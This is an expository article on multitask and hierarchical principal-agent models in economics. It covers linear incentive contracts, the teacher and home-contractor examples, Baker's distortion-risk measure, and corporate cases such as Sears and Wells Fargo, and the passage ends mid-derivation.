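# Multitask and hierarchical principal-agent models of incentive distortion

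## The basic principal-agent problem and what it leaves out

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, sets the terms on which another, the agent, works for it but cannot fully observe what the agent does. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the usual examples: a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, a company's board and its chief executive. The work benefits the principal but burdens the agent, so their interests differ. Economists began to model these problems formally around 1970, and James Mirrlees gave the first general treatment in 1975.

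Incentive distortion occurs when the principal rewards the agent on a performance measure, a quantity that both can observe, but the actions that raise the measure are not the ones that raise the value the principal wants. In multitask models, the agent has several tasks, and the measure captures only some of them. Hierarchical models add further parties between principal and agent, such as a supervisor, and are used to study whether distortion grows with the number of layers. Both modify an older, simpler model with one principal, one agent and one task.

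### One task and one bonus rate

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) sets out a version of the model in which a principal and an agent first sign a contract. The agent then chooses an action a, usually called effort, which the principal cannot see. Output is y = a + ε, where ε is a random amount, positive or negative, caused by events outside the agent's control. The agent receives the pay that the contract sets for that output. The principal cannot tell whether low output came from low effort or bad luck, a problem economists call moral hazard. Neither party has private information when they sign the contract, but the agent does after choosing an action.

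The contract is linear:

w = s + by

Here w is pay, s is a fixed salary, and b is the bonus rate, the amount pay rises for each additional unit of output. Effort costs the agent c(a), and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The principal keeps y − w.

What makes the problem hard is the agent's attitude to risk. Offer someone a coin toss for 100 or nothing, and the average prize is 50, but a risk-averse person might gladly take 40 for certain instead. That 40 is the certainty equivalent of the gamble, the sure sum a person values as much as the risky income, and the missing 10 is the risk premium. If ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and the agent's aversion to risk is a constant r, the certainty equivalent of the contract has a simple form:

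CE = s + ba − c(a) − ½rb²σ²

The agent's certainty equivalent is expected pay minus the cost of effort and a risk premium. The premium grows with the square of the bonus rate b, so doubling b quadruples the premium. The principal is assumed to care only about expected profit, (1 − b)a − s, and not about risk.

The best bonus rate now takes a few lines. The agent raises effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so c′(a) = b. Adding the agent's certainty equivalent to the principal's profit gives the total surplus, a − c(a) − ½rb²σ², from which the salary has dropped out, because s only moves money between the two. A slightly higher b raises effort by 1/c″, where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort climbs, and each extra unit of effort is worth 1 − b after its cost. It also raises the risk premium by rbσ². At the optimum the gain equals the loss:

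(1 − b)/c″ = rbσ², and therefore b* = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

If r = 1 and c(a) = ½a², then c″ = 1 and the agent's effort equals the bonus rate. Without noise (σ² = 0), the best rate is b* = 1, so the agent keeps every unit it adds. With σ² = 1, the best rate falls to 0.5. The surplus at different rates shows why.

| Noise σ² | Bonus rate b | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
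| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, full incentives under noise are exactly as bad as no incentives. The agent works as hard as anyone could want, but the compensation it needs for bearing the risk cancels the whole gain.

The same payment must both insure the agent and motivate effort. A fixed salary fully insures the agent against bad luck but gives it no financial reason to work harder. To reward effort, the principal must tie pay to output, which also depends on luck. An agent with other options will accept this risk only for a higher expected wage, so the principal bears the cost. So b* falls when the agent is more risk-averse, when output is noisier, or when effort responds less to reward.

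Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under rather strong assumptions, a linear contract is optimal for an agent who acts repeatedly and sees each result before acting again. Mirrlees had found a scheme that looks better in theory, which pays a flat wage above a very low threshold and imposes a very harsh penalty below it. The agent almost never falls below the threshold, so it bears almost no risk, yet fear of the penalty keeps it working. But the scheme depends on an agent who acts once and cannot see the results as they come in. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target who can see her running total. If she has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, she does best to push the next sale into the following month. Under a linear contract, each extra sale earns the same reward, so she gains nothing by delaying it.

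### Residual claims, floors and rents

A residual claimant, a term that recurs in the later models, is the party who keeps whatever is left after fixed payments. An agent who pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps all the output is a residual claimant. If this agent is indifferent to risk, it will choose the efficient level of effort because it receives all the gains and bears all the costs.

Limited liability sets a floor on the agent's pay, so the principal cannot collect the fee or charge in advance for anything else the agent will earn under the contract.

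An information rent is the extra pay, above the minimum needed to hire an agent, that the agent earns by knowing something the principal does not. The basic model has no information rents because both parties know the same things when they sign the contract and the principal can lower the salary until the agent is just willing to accept.

A salary floor can weaken incentives even when the agent is indifferent to risk. In the example above, such an agent has b* = 1. Suppose it could earn nothing elsewhere. Without a floor, the principal sets the salary at −0.5, so the agent in effect pays a fee, and the principal takes the whole surplus (output net of effort cost) of 0.5. If the salary cannot go below zero, a bonus rate of 1 leaves the principal with nothing, and its best linear contract has b = 0.5. The principal then earns 0.25 and the agent keeps 0.125, which the principal cannot recover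 through a fee. Total surplus falls by 0.125, to 0.375.

### What the model leaves out

In the one-task model, more information about effort never hurts. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, which he and Steven Shavell published in 1979, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it gives information about what the agent did beyond what the existing measure already reveals. He illustrates this with burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions.

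The formula also implies that b* stays above zero however noisy the measure is. Yet many employees earn a fixed wage with no bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) called a puzzle for the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The better explanation starts from an assumption implicit in the notation, rather than from extreme risk aversion among workers.

The principal's payoff in the model is y − w. Apart from wages, y is everything the principal cares about, and it is also what the contract rewards. Gibbons calls this assumption "strong but unremarked" and points out that calling y "output" hides it, as though an agent's whole contribution could be counted. If y means the total contribution, including effects on quality, on colleagues and on next year's customers, a court usually could not enforce a contract on y, so the parties have to contract on something else that they can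 measure.

Managers had long known of this problem, and the management scholar Steven Kerr gave it its best-known title in 1975 with *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. Kerr (1995) updated the examples under the same title. Society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them for publications. An insurance company wanted to pay surgical claims accurately but tracked returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when it paid too little but not when it paid too much, so the staff's working rule became "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr attributes such cases partly to a fascination with objective criteria and partly to some parts of a job being more visible than others. Gibbons concedes that "the classic agency model cannot even express Kerr's title". The model has a single quantity, y, so it cannot distinguish the A that is rewarded from the B that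 is hoped for.

Kerr's evidence is a collection of anecdotes, and he allows that in some of them the rewarder may have been getting what it wanted all along, whatever it claimed to hope for. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, went further and argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently inconsistent reward may be sensible. The objection is fair, and it is a reason for wanting a model, because we can tell a folly from a compromise only if we specify what the principal values separately from what it pays for.

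Company scandals supply harder evidence, though it needs careful interpretation. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) recount that division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. Baker and colleagues blame the choice of measure, but the bonus also had a threshold, and much of what the managers did looks like the salesperson's trick with the monthly target. A linear bonus on earnings would have removed most of the reason to shift shipments between years.

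The retailer Sears is a cleaner case. The Los Angeles Times article *State to Seek to Lift Auto Repair License of Sears* (June 1992) describes an 18-month undercover investigation by California's consumer affairs department. Its agents took cars to Sears repair shops, and most of the cars had worn brake pads and nothing else wrong. According to the department, the shops sold unnecessary repairs in 35 of 38 tests, at an average overcharge of $223. Complaints had risen by half over three years, and the department said that the increase coincided with a decision to cut mechanics' hourly wages and pay them commissions. Mechanics were also under pressure to meet quotas for particular parts, and those who missed them could be given worse shifts or dismissed. But even without quotas, commissions rewarded mechanics for selling unnecessary repairs at any point in the month, so making the pay schedule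 linear would not have removed that incentive.

These were allegations, and Sears denied wrongdoing throughout. It settled in September for up to $46.6 million in coupons and three years' probation in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992). By then its repair sales had fallen 15% nationwide. In the one-task model, with y as the profit on repairs, the contract worked because it rewarded y and mechanics produced more of it. The model has no variable for the customer trust that Sears lost.

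Wells Fargo repeated the pattern a generation later. Under pressure to meet sales goals, some of its managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. Holmström, citing a published account, puts the bank's profit from these accounts at $2.6 million and its penalties at $185 million, and says the damage to its reputation was larger still.

The simple model still works where its assumption roughly holds. Gibbons cites a study by Edward Lazear of a firm that installed car windshields and moved its workers from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept those who gained from it. A windshield is either installed or not, so the number installed comes close to measuring what the firm wants. Similarly, Baker and colleagues blame the scandals on pay based on an inappropriate measure, not on pay for performance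 as such.

A natural remedy is to have someone judge the work. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's judgement of cooperation, innovation and dependability. Such judgement can capture what a count misses, but the person who forms and reports it may have reasons to distort it. The basic model leaves this problem out because it takes y as given, so nobody has to be trusted to report it. Baker and colleagues leave bias among supervisors as a possible extension of their analysis. Kerr's updated list of follies includes a related problem with reporting, in which managers hope to hear bad news early but reward subordinates for good news, true or not.

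The one-task model therefore needs two extensions. The first gives the agent several tasks, so the contract affects how the agent divides attention among them as well as how hard the agent works. Holmstrom and Milgrom built that model in 1991, and George Baker later worked out how to measure the gap between what a contract rewards and what the principal values. The second adds tiers, so the people who set, read and report the measures are also agents with their own interests.

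## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin their 1991 paper with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good speech and writing, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm. There was already some evidence of trouble in Greenville, South Carolina, where a teacher in 1989 had given her geography pupils answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to raise her own performance rating. The opponents' case needs the multitask model, because the one-task model behind the supporters' reasoning leaves out the other work a teacher might neglect.

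### Many tasks and many bonus rates

The agent chooses a vector of efforts, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), with one entry per task. An entry can stand for hours, attention or care. These efforts bring the principal an expected benefit B(t) and cost the agent C(t). Both functions depend on the whole vector, so an hour on one task can change the cost of an hour on another. Each additional unit of effort adds less to the benefit and more to the cost than the one before (B is strictly concave and C strictly convex).

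The principal cannot see t, and may not be able to observe B(t) either. It sees signals, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average effect of the efforts on the signals and ε is noise. In the simplest version, each task has its own signal, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A badly measured task has a large variance in Σ, and a task that the principal cannot measure at all has an infinite one.

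Pay is linear in the signals:

w = αᵀx + β

Here β is the salary and α is a list of bonus rates, so αᵀx is shorthand for α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ. Adding the agent's certainty equivalent to the principal's profit cancels the pay, as it did with one task, and leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

If the errors are independent, the last term is the old risk premium summed over the tasks, ½r(α₁²σ₁² + … + αₙ²σₙ²).

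The agent adds effort to each task i until the marginal cost of that effort, Cᵢ, equals the task's bonus rate, αᵢ. Since Cᵢ can depend on t, the list of efforts on all tasks, raising one bonus rate can change effort on every task.

To find the best rates, suppose the principal wants slightly more effort on task j and no change elsewhere. It gains Bⱼ, the marginal benefit of that effort, and the agent's cost rises by Cⱼ, which equals αⱼ. But the extra effort also shifts the marginal cost of each task i by Cᵢⱼ, a second derivative of the cost function. To hold the other efforts still, the principal must adjust every bonus rate by that amount, which changes the risk premium. Gain and loss balance for all tasks when B′ = α + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα, where B′ lists the marginal benefits and [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of second derivatives. Therefore

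α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1.

If the tasks don't interact in the agent's costs and the errors are independent, the formula for each task reduces to αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ). This is the one-task result scaled by the value of the task, and the principal can set each rate separately. When the tasks interact, the principal has to set all the rates together.

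### Why the contract is linear

The model assumes that the contract is linear and that the agent chooses all its efforts once, without reacting to news about how well it is doing. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) had shown that these two assumptions, which look arbitrary, offset each other exactly.

In their model of repeated action, each period ends in one of N kinds of event (a sale or no sale, for instance). The principal may base pay on the record of events in any way, including on their order, but the best scheme makes pay a linear function of how many times each kind occurred. In the continuous version, the agent controls the drift of a Brownian motion, a path that moves randomly around a trend. The agent picks the same drift at every moment, and pay depends linearly on where the path ends. The solution is the same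 as if the agent had acted once and the principal had been limited to linear contracts.

This requires several conditions. The agent's aversion to risk must be constant, so that a lucky first week does not make it more willing to take risks in the second. The cost of effort must be financial. The agent must control only the trend, not the variability around it, and the environment must stay the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model fits best where profits build up from steady effort and pay covers a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. They acknowledge stretching the model when they apply it to ownership and job design.

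Another argument for linear contracts is that they can perform well in the worst case. Holmström traces research on such contracts from Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro in 1978 to Gabriel Carroll in 2015. Hurwicz and Shapiro used the idea to explain the 50–50 split common in sharecropping. In Carroll's model, a linear contract gives the highest guaranteed payoff to a principal who knows little about what the agent can do.

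### The teacher

Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁), which a test measures with error variance σ₁², and higher-order thinking (t₂), which no test measures. The school can set only one bonus rate, α₁, so the teacher chooses effort such that α₁ = C₁ and 0 = C₂. The tasks are substitutes if work on one makes further work on the other harder (C₁₂ > 0), and complements if it makes that work easier (C₁₂ < 0).

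The second condition ties the two efforts together. To keep C₂ at zero, the teacher responds to one more unit of t₁ by changing t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. The school therefore gains B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the extra unit, which is less than B₁ if the tasks are substitutes. The unit costs the teacher α₁. To get it, the school must also raise the bonus rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which increases the risk premium by rσ₁²α₁ times that amount. Setting gain equal to loss gives

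α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Now let B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² all equal 1, so that only C₁₂ varies. The last column repeats the calculation for a teacher who does not mind risk.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Best bonus rate | Best bonus rate if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 0.86 | 1.50 |

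The best bonus rate for basic skills ranges from 0.29 to 0.86 across the three rows, depending on how basic skills interact with a task that is not in the contract. The accuracy of the test and the value the school places on basic skills are the same in every row.

To see what happens to the teaching itself, suppose the school's benefit is t₁ + t₂ and the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. The tasks are then substitutes, with C₁₂ = 0.5. The last two terms of the cost mean that the teacher enjoys some of each kind of teaching.

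| Bonus rate on basic skills | Basic skills t₁ | Thinking skills t₂ | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.04 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

A small bonus raises the surplus, but if the school wrongly treats the tasks as independent and sets the rate at 0.50, it loses more than half the gain. Above about 0.57, it would do better with a fixed wage. At a rate of 1, the teacher puts three times as much effort into basic skills as under a fixed wage and none into thinking, and the surplus falls by a quarter.

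Holmström explains the cut in the bonus with the example of a firm that measures a salesperson's sales perfectly but measures the salesperson's effect on its reputation badly. If sales were the only task, the best bonus would equal their full value. At that rate, the value of the last sale just matches the effort it takes, so lowering the rate slightly loses almost nothing on sales and frees time for customers, which has some value. A principal can therefore encourage a task by rewarding it or by lowering the reward for tasks that compete with it, but only the second is possible when the task can't be measured.

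The formula gives a negative rate when B₁ is smaller than B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, because each unit of basic skills then displaces thinking that is worth more. But if a school charged teachers for good test results, they would soon lower the scores, which they can usually do with no loss to themselves. The best feasible rate in this case is therefore zero, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

### Work that nobody pays for

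The condition 0 = C₂ can hold only if the teacher is willing to teach some thinking skills for no extra pay, which the one-task model did not require. One-task models usually assume that an agent without a bonus does nothing. That assumption is harmless with one task, because the effort an agent would make without a bonus does not affect the best contract, but it matters a great deal with several tasks.

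Suppose instead that even the first minute of teaching thinking is a burden. If the tasks are substitutes, t₂ is then zero at every bonus rate and the school has no willing effort to protect. The best rate in the example goes back to 0.50, as if the second task did not exist. So the argument for weak incentives requires goodwill that a stronger bonus would divert. (With complements, some unpaid teaching of thinking can survive without any goodwill, because the paid work makes it easier.)

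Holmstrom and Milgrom derive most of their results from a stricter version of the model, in which the agent's cost depends only on total attention, C(t₁ + … + tₙ). An extra hour therefore adds the same cost whichever task it goes to. They also assume that the agent likes working up to some positive total, t̄, where marginal cost is zero. An agent on a fixed wage works that much. Since every division of t̄ has the same cost, the agent does not care how to divide it and will follow the principal's instructions.

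That second part requires more than an agent who likes work. A teacher with even a slight preference for one subject would no longer be indifferent and might ignore the instruction. Holmström points out that even on a fixed wage, employees also work to impress those who decide on promotions, and that visible tasks can draw effort away from less visible ones in the same way as a bonus. A firm can weaken this pull by promoting on seniority, but that also weakens the motive to work.

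### The home contractor

The best-known result in the 1991 paper concerns home remodelling. The work often finishes late, which can badly disrupt a household, and a clause rewarding on-time completion would be easy to write. Commercial building contracts often contain such a clause, but home remodelling contracts seldom do.

Let t₁ be the contractor's attention to what the homeowner cannot measure, such as courtesy, care over details and helpful advice, and let t₂ be attention to what can be measured, such as finishing on time. The contractor's cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The homeowner values both, but t₁ is essential, so the homeowner's benefit B(0, t₂) is zero for every t₂. The best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is risk-neutral (Proposition 1).

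The proof compares three contracts. With no bonus, the contractor willingly works t̄ and divides it as the homeowner asks, so she picks the most valuable division and nobody bears any risk. With any positive bonus, an hour on timeliness earns money, while an hour on details takes the same effort and earns nothing. The contractor therefore spends all of t̄ on timeliness, and the job is worth nothing. With a negative bonus, the contractor spends all of t̄ on details. The homeowner could have asked for that division under the fixed wage, so she gains nothing from the penalty. Risk makes the second and third contracts worse, but the argument holds without it.

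On this account, commercial contracts can reward timeliness because commercial work is more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention an equally plausible rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through and each change would undo the agreed deadline. The comparison with commercial work does not show which explanation is right, since standardised projects probably change less as well.

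The result that the best bonus rate is exactly zero depends on the assumption that the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes. In the teacher example, where they are imperfect substitutes, the best rate was low but positive. The result also depends on the assumption that B(0, t₂) = 0. If a job done on time but carelessly still has some value, a large bonus may beat a fixed wage by getting the contractor to work much harder on the measurable part. A very small bonus still cannot beat a fixed wage, because it shifts all the attention to timeliness and adds almost no extra work.

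If two tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent and the principal can measure both, even badly, the principal must set equal bonus rates, or the agent would abandon the task that pays less. Noise in the measure of one task then limits the rate on the other, since strong incentives for both would expose the agent to a lot of risk. This may be why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and why firms that use them often check quality carefully.

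Holmstrom and Milgrom extend the argument to people who divide their time between individual projects and team work. If nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, a bonus on individual projects draws effort away from team work. They add in passing that piece rates may therefore be "especially dysfunctional in large hierarchies", but the model does not prove this. The reasoning applies to any organisation where much of the work is shared and individual contributions are hard to see. Those conditions may well be more common in large hierarchies, but the model has no layers of management, so it does not show that adding one makes the distortion worse.

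### Risk aversion and shared objectives

With one task, making the agent the residual claimant solves the problem if the agent is risk-neutral. With several tasks this can fail, because the principal may not observe its benefit well enough to transfer it to the agent. A school, for example, cannot sell a teacher the future value of pupils who think clearly. In the first table above, removing risk aversion raises the best rate for substitutes from 0.29 to 0.50, still half of what the school would pay if the tasks were independent. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, a point George Baker reached separately in a model with a risk-neutral agent.

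The noise in the measures is not essential either. Suppose the agent can use up resources to inflate the measure. A stronger bonus then produces more real work and more waste, so the principal has to balance the two. For some forms of the cost of manipulation, the best bonus rates are exactly the same as in the model with noise.

The conflict of interest, however, is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the case B = −C, in which anything that benefits the principal lowers the agent's private cost by the same amount. An agent on a fixed wage (α = 0) minimises C and so maximises B, which gives the principal the best possible outcome even though it observes nothing. A bonus on any one task would only pull the agent away from this choice and add risk.

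The home contractor falls between this case and ordinary conflict. He does not share the homeowner's objective, but a fixed wage works because he does not mind pursuing it up to t̄. Hidden effort and poor measurement therefore cause harm only when the agent's interests differ from the principal's. In that situation, the principal can change more than the bonus rate.

### Restricting outside activities

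An employer can make its own work more attractive to an agent by forbidding the alternatives. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides time between the employer's task and several kinds of personal business. Each hour on the task is worth p to the employer and earns the agent a bonus at rate α. The employer can forbid a personal activity entirely but cannot limit the time spent on it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls far more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours.

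The agent spends time on each permitted activity until the next hour there is worth only α. The agent's total working time does not depend on which activities the principal permits, so banning one shifts its hours to the principal's task. The principal should therefore permit an activity only if the hours the agent would spend on it are worth more there than in the principal's task.

Suppose an hour of the principal's task is worth 1 to the principal, and t hours of a sideline are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the agent. If the bonus rate is 0.8, the agent spends 0.7 hours on the sideline. Those hours are worth 0.81 to the agent, more than the 0.7 they would have been worth on the principal's task. The principal should permit the sideline, because the agent will accept a lower salary in return. If the rate is 0.3, the agent spends 1.2 hours on the same sideline, which are worth 1.08 to the agent but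 would have been worth 1.2 on the principal's task. The principal should now ban the sideline, because the weaker bonus leads the agent to spend too much time on it.

Agents with strong bonuses should therefore have more freedom, and agents whose work is hard to measure should have less. The rigid rules of a bureaucracy may be a sensible response to poor measurement. Holmström agrees, and adds that working from home is better suited to pay for output because it offers many competing uses of time. An employer may even have good reason to ban the more valuable of two activities if it is the one people are tempted to spend too long on. Holmström and Milgrom include collusion between employees among the activities that organisations try to exclude.

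### Who owns the asset

Ownership changes what an agent gains from unmeasured work. Suppose a job consists of producing output for sale now, which the principal measures with some error, and looking after an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. Nobody can measure the change in the asset's value well enough to base pay on it, but the asset's owner gains or loses from it anyway. An employee uses an asset the firm owns, while an independent contractor owns the asset.

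The reasoning about the home contractor also applies to the employee. A bonus on output draws all his attention away from the asset, so if both activities matter enough, the firm should pay a fixed wage. An independent contractor already profits from looking after the asset, so without a reward for output he would give it too much care and produce too little. His bonus rate must therefore be positive, and if there is no noise, a rate of 1 leads him to make the best choice on both tasks.

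A contractor who owns the asset he works with bears the risk in both his output and the asset's value. The noisier these are and the more he dislikes risk, the more attractive employment becomes, because an employee on a fixed wage bears neither risk. This is consistent with a newspaper paying freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also use this reasoning to interpret data on sales forces and franchised restaurants.

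In the model, strong incentives and asset ownership should go together. An employee who received a contractor's bonus but did not own the asset would neglect it. The bonus alone therefore does not explain a contractor's good work.

### Dividing tasks between people

If two tasks compete for one person's attention, the principal may be able to give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical agents and many small tasks that the principal can divide between them in any way. They find that the principal should never make both agents responsible for the same task.

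Sharing tasks between agents adds risk because even a small share of a task requires the full bonus rate. An agent works on a task only if the rate covers the marginal cost of attention. Take two tasks whose measures each have a variance of 1, two agents with risk aversion r = 1, and a bonus rate of 0.5. If the agents share both tasks, each bears the noise in both measures and needs a risk premium of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If each takes one whole task, they do the same amount of work and the total premium falls to 0.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom believed that this was the incentive literature's first formal derivation of the principle of unity of responsibility, which underlies the theory of hierarchy.

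They also find that the employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure. One agent gets the easily measured tasks, with a strong bonus and a heavier workload, while the other gets the hard-to-measure tasks, with a weaker bonus and less work. This holds even though the agents are identical, because one badly measured task in a job lowers the bonus on every other task in it. Holmström mentions a proposal by the economist Derek Neal to apply this to schools by having specialist teachers, who would not be responsible for narrow test results, teach social and other "soft" skills.

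Firms may narrow jobs even when workers are indifferent to risk. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) studies such workers when they are protected by limited liability. The firms in his model narrow the scope of jobs because workers would otherwise work hard on the tasks that turn out to pay well and neglect the others.

Separating tasks is often impossible, however. A worker who makes a part determines both how quickly and how well it is made, so the employer cannot assign speed and quality to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates the employer's freedom to group tasks. The model also assumes that measurement errors are independent. If the same outside events affect two tasks, the employer has another reason to give them to different agents, because comparing the agents' results helps it filter out luck.

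### Complements and nonlinear contracts

All the results from the home contractor to the division of tasks assume that attention is interchangeable between tasks, which rules out complements. If the tasks are complements in the agent's costs, the main advice reverses. With C₁₂ = −0.5 in the teacher example, raising the bonus on basic skills from zero to its best level of 0.86 increases basic teaching from 2 to 3.14 and the teaching of thinking from 2 to 2.57. This could happen if drilling pupils in the basics shows a teacher how each of them thinks. The opponents of test-based pay were therefore making a factual claim about teachers' costs, which cannot be verified from the model alone.

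The effect of rewarding one task on effort in another depends on whether one task makes the other easier for the agent to do. The school may believe that reasoning is worth more to a pupil who can already read. The second derivatives of B describe that relationship, but they do not appear in the formula for α, and a teacher with no stake in B has no reason to respond to them.

Dropping the restriction to linear contracts affects some results more than others. Proposition 1 still holds, by a short extension of its proof. A payment based only on timeliness does not reward the unmeasured work. If the contractor does some of that work anyway, he must be indifferent to working another hour, so his total attention is t̄. A fixed wage already gets him to supply t̄ and divide it in the best way. If he does none of the unmeasured work, the job is worth nothing. So no bonus, threshold or penalty based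 on timeliness can improve on a fixed wage.

The exact rates in the teacher example are less certain because they depend on a linear contract and the conditions that justify it. One condition is that the agent cannot change the amount of noise. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) drops this condition and lets the agent add random variation to output at no cost. If the agent is indifferent to risk and protected by limited liability, linear contracts still maximise profit, because an agent whose pay rose faster at high output would gamble to reach it. If the agent is risk-averse, the best contract may be curved over part of its range.

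Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a different class of contracts, such as those for a manager who oversees several projects, and allow tasks to be complements or substitutes. They find that effort is too concentrated on some tasks and that managers take too little risk. The best schemes are also generally "fragile", in that a small change in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. The home contractor also responds abruptly to a tiny bonus, but by moving effort to another task instead of withdrawing it.

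This sensitivity matters in practice because the principal needs to know a lot to choose the right rates. In the teacher example, the school needs to know C₁₂, which describes the teacher's private costs, and the teacher has a stake in how the school estimates them. If the school took the two tasks for complements, it would set the bonus at 0.86. If they were actually substitutes with C₁₂ = 0.5, that bonus would give a joint surplus of 1.71, compared with 2.00 under a fixed wage. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2014) starts from the common suggestion that an agent who knows the environment better than the principal can game the incentive scheme.

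## How distortion and risk decide the worth of a performance measure

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, modelled an agent who knows more than the principal about the effects of its work. Before acting, the agent sees how much its effort will add to the principal's value and to the performance measure. In the one-task model, a bonus rate of 1 leads a risk-neutral agent to choose the ideal effort. Baker showed that when the contract rewards something other than the principal's objective, generally no bonus rate will lead the agent to choose that effort, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

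To see why, suppose effort a costs the agent ½a², and good and poor days are equally common. Each unit of effort adds 1.5 to the principal's value on a good day and 0.5 on a poor day, so the ideal effort is also 1.5 on good days and 0.5 on poor days. The table compares three measures, each of which rises by an average of 1 per unit of effort.

| Effect of effort on the measure (good day, poor day) | Best bonus rate | Effort (good day, poor day) | Share of ideal surplus |
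|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 80% |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9 | 36% |

With the third measure, the agent works three times as hard on the days when its work is worth least. Changing the bonus rate changes effort on both kinds of day by the same proportion, so it can't correct the timing.

The same thing happens when the agent divides effort between tasks instead of days. Baker (2002) used a multitask model in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* to describe any performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. He argued that many hard problems in contract design are trade-offs between the two.

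### The share of the ideal surplus

The agent chooses a list of efforts, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). These determine the principal's value y and the performance measure p:

y = f·a + ε and p = g·a + φ

The vector f lists how much a unit of each effort adds to value, and g lists how much it adds to the measure. The dot product f·a is f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, and the length of a vector such as g, written |g|, is the square root of g·g. The noise in value is ε, the noise in the measure is φ, and σ² is now the variance of φ. ε doesn't affect the analysis because the principal is risk-neutral. Pay is w = s + bp, and the agent's cost of effort is ½|a|².

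Gibbons warns that this cost function rules out a potentially important case, in which tasks compete for the agent's attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher neglects thinking skills because working on basic skills makes thinking skills harder to teach. With this cost function, the agent neglects a task only if the performance measure does not reward it, and does no work without a reward.

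An extra unit of effort on task i costs the agent aᵢ and earns it bgᵢ, so the agent chooses a = bg. The surplus is therefore

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rb²σ²

where the terms are the value produced, the cost of effort and the risk premium. Raising b slightly adds f·g to the value, b|g|² to the cost of effort and brσ² to the premium. Setting the gain equal to the two losses gives the best rate:

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

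At this rate the surplus is ½(f·g)²/(|g|² + rσ²). If the principal could simply dictate the efforts, it would choose a = f, and the surplus would be ½|f|². Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, dividing the first surplus by the second gives

share of the ideal surplus = cos²θ / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

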